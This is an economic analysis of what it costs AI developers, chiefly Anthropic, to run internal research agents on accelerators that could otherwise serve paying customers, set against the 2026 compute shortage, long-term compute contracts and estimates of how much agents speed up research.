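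The opportunity cost also depends on which model the agents use. Customers pay $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, so running agents on it would forgo about $2.4 billion a year in revenue from output tokens alone. On Sonnet 5.5, which sells for $10 per million, the loss would be about half a billion dollars.

The least certain number is the writing speed. Agents spend much of their time waiting for tests and training runs to finish, so few would write continuously. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens over 21 hours while searching biological data, or about three tokens a second per agent. If all 30,000 agents worked at that rate, and every token were an output token, the forgone sales would be about $55 million a year, less than a seventeenth of the first estimate. Searching data may use unusually few tokens,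 and coding agents could easily use many times more.

Most customers also pay less than $20 per million tokens on average. 22V Research (2026) assumed a blended price of $1.75 per million tokens in a rough estimate of Anthropic's revenue. At that price, the tokens that the 30,000 agents in the example read and write would be worth $4.2 billion a year, which is between the cached and uncached results. Applying the price only to the tokens they write gives $83 million, but that is a mistake because a blended price already reflects the many cheaper tokens that customers send for each one they get back.

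The token estimates can also be converted into compute costs. If each dollar spent on serving brings in $6.8 of revenue, $0.95 billion of sales requires about $140 million of compute a year. That is roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual spending on training, research and internal use, at its pace in the first half of 2026. The uncached estimate comes to about 13%, and the published accounts are consistent with either figure.

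None of these figures includes the training runs that agents launch. As with any other use of accelerators, the opportunity cost of those runs depends on whether the particular chips could have served customers and how much revenue that would have brought in.

### Hard cases

An accelerator-hour at night may have no opportunity cost. Most people who use Claude for work do so during the day, and a developer needs enough chips for its busiest hours, so some would be idle at other times. 22V Research assumed in an investment note that Anthropic uses 60% of its capacity, which would leave plenty of room for agents. Anthropic says that it is consistently short of compute, but it could be short at noon and still have spare chips at three in the morning. If the 30,000 agents used otherwise idle chips for eight hours a day, their yearly cost in the first estimate would fall from $0.95 billion to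 $0.63 billion.

The developer can also sell those quiet hours. Anthropic offers a discount on batch work, which doesn't need an immediate response. A customer who wants a million documents summarised by Friday is happy to have it done overnight. An agent's night-time hour therefore costs the discounted price until the developer runs out of such customers, and nothing after that.

When paying customers are waiting, an agent's accelerator-hour costs the developer the same whether it comes from them or from free users, because opportunity cost depends on the hour's best alternative use. When Anthropic was short of compute, it limited free use of its products and raised some prices, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. If a developer cuts free use further to make room for its agents, it loses almost no revenue that quarter, and later loses only the free users who would have subscribed.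 But it could have sold those hours to the waiting customers, so the forgone sales still count as a cost of running the agents.

Serving free users also has an opportunity cost. Stratechery argues that ChatGPT's huge free audience is a burden for OpenAI as long as businesses would pay for the same compute, and that Meta can serve consumers at no opportunity cost because it has no enterprise or cloud business. The claim about Meta goes too far, because Meta also trains models and does research, and its researchers can't use the accelerator-hours it spends serving consumers.

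Clusters built for training are harder to price. An experiment on one may still displace customers. But if the cluster uses a new kind of chip that the serving software doesn't support, the developer can't yet use it to sell inference. The best alternative is then another training run or experiment, and the cost is whatever that would have contributed. Another company may also want to rent the hardware itself, as SpaceX found with Colossus 1. Once a developer has such an offer, an hour of its own research costs at least the rent it turns down.

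Some agents may run on a model that the developer considers too dangerous to sell. Its tokens have no market price, but the same chips could run a model that the developer does sell, so the cost is what that model would earn in the same hours. The comparison is easy for Anthropic's current models because Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, and Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organisations, are variants of the same underlying model, according to Observer. Chips running an agent on Mythos could instead serve Fable's customers. If an unreleased model has no such variant on sale, the developer would have to count accelerator-hours rather than tokens.

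Finally, an agent may do the work of a paid engineer. The wages saved are a benefit to weigh against the forgone sales, and they don't reduce the value of the accelerator-hour. Each agent costs the company about $32,000 a year in forgone sales in the first token estimate, and about $63,000 with cached re-reading. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, an agent that truly replaced one would be a bargain even if the forgone sales were several times higher.

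Agents don't seem to replace staff so directly at Anthropic, where headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express, even as Claude came to write most of the company's code. Anthropic might have hired even more people without the agents, but no one can observe how many. The $6.6 million of revenue per employee doesn't measure the value of an engineer either, because it is an average and most of that revenue would remain if any one person left.

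Experiments add to the cost of choosing the agent only if a human engineer would not have run them. The engineer would also launch training runs on the same accelerators. But if the agent launches twice as many because it works all night, the extra runs may cost more than the agent's own inference and the engineer's salary combined.

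## Capacity shortages and the pressure for revenue

An accelerator-hour used by a research agent costs the developer most when customers are waiting for capacity, as they were for much of 2026. Developers that have signed long-term contracts for compute are also under pressure to earn enough revenue to pay for it.

### The 2026 compute crunch

Traffic through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software call its models, rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. At that pace, it would grow about ninefold in a year. Much of the new demand came from agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots do.

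Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, and its service suffered. Claude's API was up for 98.95% of the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. The 99.99% uptime that software companies typically promise would allow about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

Chip rental prices also rose. Renting a Blackwell, then among Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, cost $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier, according to an index from the data company Ornn. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, had already raised its prices by more than 20% and begun asking smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. Chips usually get cheaper with age, but the hourly price of the older H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in the year to October, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan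 Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

### Token demand against supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the tokens the world's chips could produce with the tokens people might want. Its supply estimate is based on the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had sold in large racks by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. It estimates how many tokens these GPUs could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a strong open model with about a trillion weights.

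| Length of prompt, for a 1,000-token reply | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million GPUs |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Prompt length matters so much because longer prompts slow both stages of inference. The chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast they process the prompt. Their memory speed limits how fast they write the reply, because they must reread the stored results for the whole conversation before each token. Epoch AI calculated both rates from the chips' specifications, then adjusted the result to match 111 test runs, which lowered it by more than a third.

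By the figures in this table, an agent with a 128,000-token history uses as much capacity to write 1,000 tokens as 40 users with short prompts. Prompt caching would narrow the difference, because these figures are for chips that process every prompt in full.

Epoch AI estimated potential demand by extrapolating from heavy users. Meta's staff each used about a million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold.

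The ratio of demand to supply therefore almost triples each year, but when demand overtakes supply depends on the starting point. With 6 billion tokens of supply and 4 billion of demand, it takes less than five months. With 20 billion and 200 million, it takes more than four years. If all the work has very long prompts, the high estimate of demand already exceeds supply. Epoch AI concludes that a crunch is probably near, particularly for agents, but calls its estimates highly uncertain. The growth rates seem more reliable than any predicted date for the crunch.

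The supply estimate also assumes that all of those chips serve users. Anthropic spends about two thirds of its compute budget on training, research and internal use. If all developers kept two thirds of their chips for themselves, the shortage would begin about a year sooner.

### Ways to ration compute

A developer that runs short of capacity can raise its prices, which reserves capacity for the customers who value it most but risks losing customers to rivals. In early April OpenAI moved business customers of its coding agent, Codex, from flat prices per message to charges per token, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. This raised the price mainly for heavy users. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, shows that Anthropic's token prices later fell 49% between late August and late November, while rents on one type of Blackwell chip rose 48%. More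 efficient models explain some of the fall in token prices, and competition probably explains some too.

Usage caps cost companies less at first because subscribers have already paid, but companies lose revenue later if those subscribers cancel. In late March Anthropic limited the tokens that subscribers could use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. One customer complained of reaching the limit on Claude Code in 45 minutes. GitHub also capped use of its Copilot coding assistant in April, and Windsurf, another coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas.

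Anthropic also temporarily offered double usage outside peak hours. Moving customers to quiet hours costs a developer almost nothing if its chips would otherwise be idle, but it uses up the hours when research agents could run at no cost.

If a developer does none of this, its service degrades. Retool, a software company, prefers Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for its own agent product but switched to OpenAI's model because of the outages. The direct loss from downtime was probably small. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, so losing 1.05% of it would have cost about $50 million, even if no customer came back later to finish the work. Losing customers like Retool could cost much more.

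The developer can also rent more chips. SpaceX's first agreement with Anthropic covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. That is about $5.30 per GPU-hour, including processors, storage and networking. This rate is about 30% more than the April hourly price of a Blackwell, although many of the chips were older than Blackwells.

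Some computing capacity isn't for rent at any price. Amodei called Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, to ask for chips, but Meta decided not to supply them for now. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said she spends "a lot of time trying to find any last-minute compute available".

Finally, a developer can take chips from its other work. OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products, which moved compute from one group of users to another. Public cases of a developer moving chips from research to customers are harder to find. SpaceX came close when it rented out Colossus 1. But the site's mixture of chips suited Grok poorly, and Bloomberg reported that SpaceX also had trouble with latency, the lag in passing data, between Colossus 1 and its other data centres (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceX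 therefore gave up less than the size of the site suggests.

A developer that takes chips from productive research may not notice the effect on revenue for months. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so taking chips from a research team in one quarter could reduce the company's sales two quarters later.

### Competition for chips inside Google

Google designs its own accelerators, but its researchers have to compete for them. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then at Google's AI lab, found that the company's Gemini model couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he wouldn't get enough compute to work on the problem, so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, he left and founded a startup. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in 2024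 after deciding that Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training.

When Anna Goldie planned to leave Google DeepMind, the company offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway, and says her startup has since secured about as much as Google had offered.

Researchers who leave to found companies have a reason to describe their old employer as slow and bureaucratic. Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute, which balances the needs of current customers with long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company's leaders make sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, but he also says the company is short of compute in the near term. Google's cloud business has a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracted work.

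The best-known departure is Noam Shazeer's. Google paid $2.7 billion to bring him back in 2024. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards, according to Hindustan Times. The article doesn't establish that he left because of the cut. It also cites people familiar with the matter as saying that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

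In several of these cases, the chips went to other research. Shazeer's team lost compute to another project, and Dai says Google paused some research for about a quarter in 2024 because of a large training run. Researchers told the Los Angeles Times that they sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers, but no one has published how many chips moved from research to serving those customers.

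Google once ran an internal market for chip time, where the price moved with demand. Researchers at Google Brain, a lab that Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, received credits to spend there. Such a price measures what an hour of chip time is worth to the next research project in line. If a cloud division had to bid in the same market, the price would also reflect what customers would pay, and managers could use it to see the opportunity cost of running an agent.

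Research agents would lengthen the queue for chips, because each one can launch experiments that compete with human researchers' experiments. A developer that gives its agents priority may save on salaries but lose researchers who can get chips elsewhere.

### Compute bills that run to 2045

Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and the rest runs to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Agreements with no fixed amount could add $150 billion to $175 billion, Mint reports.

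Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimum is $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays payment. It can't cancel most of these contracts unless the provider commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

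The agreements with SpaceX are much less binding. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion on them through 2029, with spending reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. But either side can use the 90-day exit clause to end the contracts as early as April and June 2027.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would total about $68 billion. That would not quite cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, even before the company pays its staff or its sales partners. From then until the end of 2030, the payments due average about $117 billion a year. These contracts make sense only if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing quickly.

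Strictly, a bill that Anthropic owes whether it runs agents or sells inference doesn't change the opportunity cost of an agent's hour. The bill matters if the company runs short of cash, because it then needs revenue this quarter more than a better model next year.

Anthropic is a long way from that point. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted by thezvi. The $147 billion it had available at the end of September, including credit, plus about $79 billion from its stock listing would cover three years of payments at next year's rate, even with no revenue. For the next year or two, the commitments give Anthropic little reason to cut back its research.

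### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when its operating margin was minus 3%, according to Observer. The slowdown could be due to a shortage of compute, a limit on demand, or the models themselves. thezvi suggests that customers disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and that Anthropic's data retention rules put some customers off Fable. Others attribute the slowdown to customers using less AI in the summer quarter.

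Each explanation implies a different opportunity cost for an hour of agent research. If Anthropic lacked chips, each hour of research used compute the company could have sold, and moving that compute to customers would have raised revenue immediately. If its models had fallen behind, extra capacity would have sold poorly, and more research was the better response. If demand had dipped seasonally, the opportunity cost of research would have been lower for a few months.

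The evidence for a shortage is good. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its compute, and it paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity. But its rivals were buying chips in the same tight market, so a shortage doesn't easily explain why Anthropic slipped relative to OpenAI. Model quality probably played a part. thezvi expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5. A recovery wouldn't show how much each factor contributed, because Opus 5.5 is a better model and also needs less compute per task.

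### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising a record $81.3 billion in its IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but closed below the offer price the following Tuesday.

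Shareholders now see Anthropic's results every quarter. Running research agents raises compute costs in the current quarter, while any benefit comes later and is hard to trace. This gives managers a reason to favour selling inference, especially after a weak quarter. A low share price would also make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares.

Outside shareholders have little formal power to make Anthropic put revenue first. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust is meant to elect a majority of the board. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei wrote on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", a promise that was still untested.

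Some investors may want more internal research. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have its AI systems improve their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors who bought shares on that basis have little reason to object when research agents use compute that could have served customers, at least until growth disappoints again.

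OpenAI is still raising money from private investors. The Financial Times reported that it was struggling to complete its latest funding round even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* (2026). A developer that raises less than it planned has to cover more of its compute bill from sales, so OpenAI may face pressure to increase revenue sooner than Anthropic.

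### Signs of slack

By early December 2026, some companies had more compute than they could use. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers believe some AI startups rented too many servers. World Journal relays a report that one well-known startup had begun reselling its surplus even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month.

SpaceX also cut its rents. Parekh collected the prices below for November, and the two earlier ones are from Ornn's index.

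| Chip and terms | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Blackwell, February 2026 | $2.75 |
| Blackwell, April 2026 | $4.08 |
| Blackwell, small clusters from SpaceX, before the November cut | $15.00 to $15.50 |
| Blackwell, small clusters from SpaceX, after the cut | $10 to $12 |
| H200 (an older chip), market rate, late November | $6.53 |
| H200, SpaceX's offer for early 2027 | about $5 |

The terms differ, so these prices aren't strictly comparable, but SpaceX was asking more for an old chip in November than the market price of a new one during the spring crunch. Rents had fallen from a much higher peak.

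Reports disagree about how far GPU rental prices have fallen. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), an executive at one company that sells inference said that prices for multi-year leases on some of Nvidia's best chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. Another had just signed leases at up to 20% below October's average, while Ornn's on-demand price for one Blackwell model fell only 8.8%. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers, though people with surplus chips have the most reason to attend. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* (2026) reports that rents were 20% to 70% higher than a year earlier.

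Most of the surplus also seems to belong to companies other than the ones short of chips. A startup that overestimated its growth can have idle chips while a frontier developer turns customers away. Reselling moves the chips to buyers who need them, but a frontier developer may not want a cluster of a few hundred GPUs, which is of little use for a large training run.

The signs at Anthropic are mixed. It reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. But Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. That would be more than four times the total capacity SpaceX expected to have running at the end of October. Musk has an interest in saying so, and Anthropic has announced no such order.

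In June, JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

Spare capacity makes research agents cheaper to run because an hour of agent time displaces less revenue when fewer customers are waiting, and lower rents make replacement capacity cheaper. At SpaceX's new price, 50,000 H200s would cost about $2.2 billion a year, compared with $2.9 billion at the market rate. If Anthropic is giving them up anyway, presumably either it expects neither its customers nor its own agents to get that much value from them, or it can do the same work more cheaply on newer chips.

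Running agents on idle chips that a developer has already paid for is even cheaper. But if a broker could rent out an H200 for $5 an hour, running an agent on it costs the developer $5 an hour in lost revenue.

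## What internal research agents give back

A developer that gives accelerators to research agents loses sales now in the hope of larger benefits later. Agents can make its models cheaper to run, help it finish better models sooner, and do work that it would otherwise pay people to do. Cheaper serving is the easiest benefit to value, because the developer can compare the inference it saves directly with the inference it gave up. Finishing a better model sooner is probably worth more, but its value depends on how much agents speed up research, which even the developers struggle to measure.

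### Cheaper serving

Suppose a developer takes a share d of the accelerators that serve its customers and uses them for T months, so that its agents can improve the serving software. It gives up dT months of its full output. Suppose the project works, and every accelerator then produces a fraction g more tokens. Once the chips return to customers, the developer gains g months of output each month. It breaks even after:

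payback time in months = dT / g

If a project takes 10% of a developer's compute for three months, the developer gives up 0.3 months of output. A 5% gain in throughput then adds 0.05 months of output each month, so the developer breaks even six months after the project ends, or nine months after it begins.

The rule leaves out the price of a token because a constant price applies equally to the tokens lost and the tokens gained. If the price halves before the gain arrives, payback takes 12 months instead of six. Anthropic's token prices fell by about half between late August and late November 2026. Growth in serving capacity shortens the payback because the gain also applies to chips the developer adds later. If capacity grows 2.3-fold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on serving did, a project that would have paid back in six months does so in four to five.

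The gain also has to last. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a speed-up that works on only one model might be obsolete by the time it breaks even. Better caching or scheduling software can carry over to the next model. The developer's engineers might also have made the same improvement four months later without taking chips from customers. In that case the project's only benefit is four months of the speed-up, which adds 0.2 months of output, less than the 0.3 months lost to the project.

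Some projects fail, so the gains from successful projects must also make up for the output given up on failed ones. If one project in three works, the developer gives up 0.9 months of output for each 5% gain and takes 18 months to recover that output.

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40%. If all of that came from using less compute, the same chips could do 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as many tasks, a much bigger gain of 67%. Because the 40% includes price cuts as well as efficiency gains, the table also applies the rule to smaller falls in compute per task. It again assumes the developer diverts 10% of its serving capacity for three months.

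| Fall in compute per task | Gain in throughput (g) | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 2 weeks |
| 20% | 25% | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 11% | 12 weeks |
| 5% | 5% | 6 months |

These short payback times assume that a tenth of serving capacity was enough to produce the gain, but Opus 5.5 came out of Anthropic's whole research programme. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 2.5 times as much on compute for training, research and internal use as on serving paying customers. Those six months of spending equal at least 15 months of serving output. Recovering that output would take at least 22 months with a 67% gain and at least five years with a 25% gain.

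That comparison is too harsh, because customers would not have bought three and a half times as much inference at the same prices, and much of the research was for other models. Even so, cheaper serving probably can't justify a research budget of this size by itself. It can much more easily justify the small part of the budget spent on agents working on serving software.

Agents seem well suited to optimising inference. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they give this work as an example. An agent can rewrite serving code, run it, time it and try again, using only the few chips that hold one copy of the model. If such a project takes 1% of serving capacity for three months, a 5% gain in capacity recovers that amount in less than three weeks.

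Improvements get harder to find, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel, a low-level routine that does the chip's arithmetic, can at most double in speed if it already runs at 50% efficiency. And if half of the compute for a request goes to parts that agents can't improve, even unlimited progress on the other half only doubles throughput. If successive projects yield gains of 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% for the same effort, and the first has a payback time of six months, the next two take 12 and 24 months. The developer should stop when payback takes longer than the gain will last.

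Two similar tests, in which AI speeds up the code that trains a small model, illustrate how much the starting code matters. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, so the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

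METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, started from code with much less room for improvement. The code came from a public contest to train a small model quickly, in which 82 successive improvements had made the program 33 times as fast. Six AI models started from a late version, with up to $10,000 each to spend on compute, and made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% speed-up, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. At that rate, an agent that spends the full $10,000 has to find a speed-up of about 4% to match a person.

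Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, such agents have mostly found the easiest improvements, the equivalent of low-hanging apples. A developer can therefore expect good returns when it first puts agents on neglected code, and lower returns as it adds more agents to the same code.

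### Labour and experiments

Better models depend on research, which needs both labour and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. In their model, human researchers, the inference that runs AI researchers, and experiment compute combine to raise algorithmic efficiency.

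Adding agents increases the labour but not the experiments, so its effect depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means that a research team with few chips can make up for it by thinking harder and writing better code. A low σ means that the extra labour waits for experiments to finish. A standard formula for research output R, giving labour L and experiment compute E equal weight, is:

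R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L times E. The table shows the effect of multiplying a developer's research labour while experiment compute stays fixed. The last column compares the value of one more unit of labour after the tenfold increase with its value before.

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | Research output with 100 times the labour | Value of the next unit of labour after a tenfold increase |
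|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 66% of its original value |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 3% |

At a σ of 0.5, research output can never more than double, however many agents the developer adds. Each new agent adds less research than the last, but the sales it displaces don't shrink in the same way, so the developer soon reaches a point where the next agent displaces sales worth more than the research it adds. After the tenfold increase in labour, one more unit of experiment compute adds about 3.3 times as much as it did before. The developer should therefore use any accelerators it takes from customers for experiments, or move some from its agents to experiments.

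There are good reasons to think σ is low. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Small experiments may also miss what matters in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

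Large experiments need more compute every year. The compute used in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a convincing test of an idea takes a fixed fraction of the compute in a leading training run, and a developer's stock of chips grows as fast as the world's, the developer could run between a sixth and a third fewer such tests each year, while the number of agents proposing them kept rising.

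In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have had critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as we would expect if computing power for experiments were scarce. However, the replacement work may have been less valuable than the work it displaced.

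The case for a high σ is that good labour makes each experiment use less compute or yield more information. If an agent doubles the speed of the training code, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Agents can also keep chips from standing idle. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days.

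Agents may also learn to pick better experiments. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone down an unproductive path. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because the researcher was known to have chosen badly at each of these moments, the improvement between models is more informative than the win rates themselves, which don't show that Claude has better judgement in general.

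Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ directly in 2025 by looking at how developers responded when the relative prices of labour and compute changed. If the two are good substitutes, a developer buys much more compute and hires far fewer researchers when chips get cheaper relative to salaries. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether the compute an experiment needs grows with the size of the leading models. Another is probably that developers have expanded their staff and chips at similar rates, two- to threefold a year for staff and about threefold for chips, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

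Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't commit to a particular formula. They suggest that developers randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the first two answers were close to zero and the third was large, σ would be low.

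Until someone does this, a developer's spending is a clue to how much it believes agents contribute to research. If a developer divides its research budget sensibly, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Doubling agents' inference would then raise research effort by about 3.5% if inference takes 5% of the budget, and by about 15% if it takes 20%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% at most. Cunningham and colleagues think inference is probably still a small part of research spending compared with salaries and experiments.

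### How much faster research has become

AI developers produce most of the evidence on research acceleration, and the numbers that sound most impressive are usually the least informative. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, more than 80% in May 2026, and more than 90% by September. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

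Its filing gave a figure of 45 times for the third quarter. The two figures may not be comparable, because one is for a typical engineer and the other is an average, which a few very heavy users can pull up. If they are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a quarter, and it's hard to believe that research did too.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is based on tasks rather than lines of code. The company used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate its AI research and development work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than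 90%, and no area reached AL5.

Tasks that Claude leads can still take people a lot of time to specify and check. If we generously assume they take none, and everything else goes at the old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also made the tasks it collaborates on go 1.5 times as fast, research would go about 1.9 times as fast overall. So even an optimistic reading of the index is compatible with less than a doubling of research speed.

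Anthropic similarly said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Individual researchers gave a higher figure. Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams in March, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic had earlier relied mainly on a survey of just 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research, because the model scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests for them to be useful.

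A company can speed up by much less than its individual researchers do. If agents make half of the research process four times as fast and leave the other half unchanged, the whole process goes 1.6 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into a textbook case of this, with human review of code becoming the new constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than at any time since it began tracking this in January 2025, but it had also acquired much more compute.

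OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that, in the previous six months, its researchers' agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It judged success with an AI classifier, which left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true rate of unaided success may be lower or higher. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens that the agents produced.

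Outside evidence is thin. METR's speed contest is an independent test, but it covers one narrow task. An influential trial cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. Those tools are now old, but people can evidently badly misjudge how much AI helps them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

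### What a faster schedule is worth

Agents can pay for themselves even if they speed up research by well under a factor of two. Suppose that a new Anthropic model is due in six months and will raise revenue by 10%. If agents make research s times as fast, the model arrives in 6/s months. At the third-quarter revenue rate of about $5.7 billion a month, each month gained is worth about $0.57 billion.

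The cost is the sales that the agents displace while they work. For 30,000 agents with cached re-reading, the illustrative estimate was $1.9 billion a year, or about $0.16 billion a month. The extra earnings from an earlier model equal the displaced sales when the acceleration, s, is about 1.28. At an acceleration of 1.2, the model arrives a month early and earns an extra $0.57 billion, but the agents displace $0.79 billion of sales over five months. At 1.5, it arrives two months early and earns an extra $1.13 billion, while the agents displace $0.63 billion over four months.

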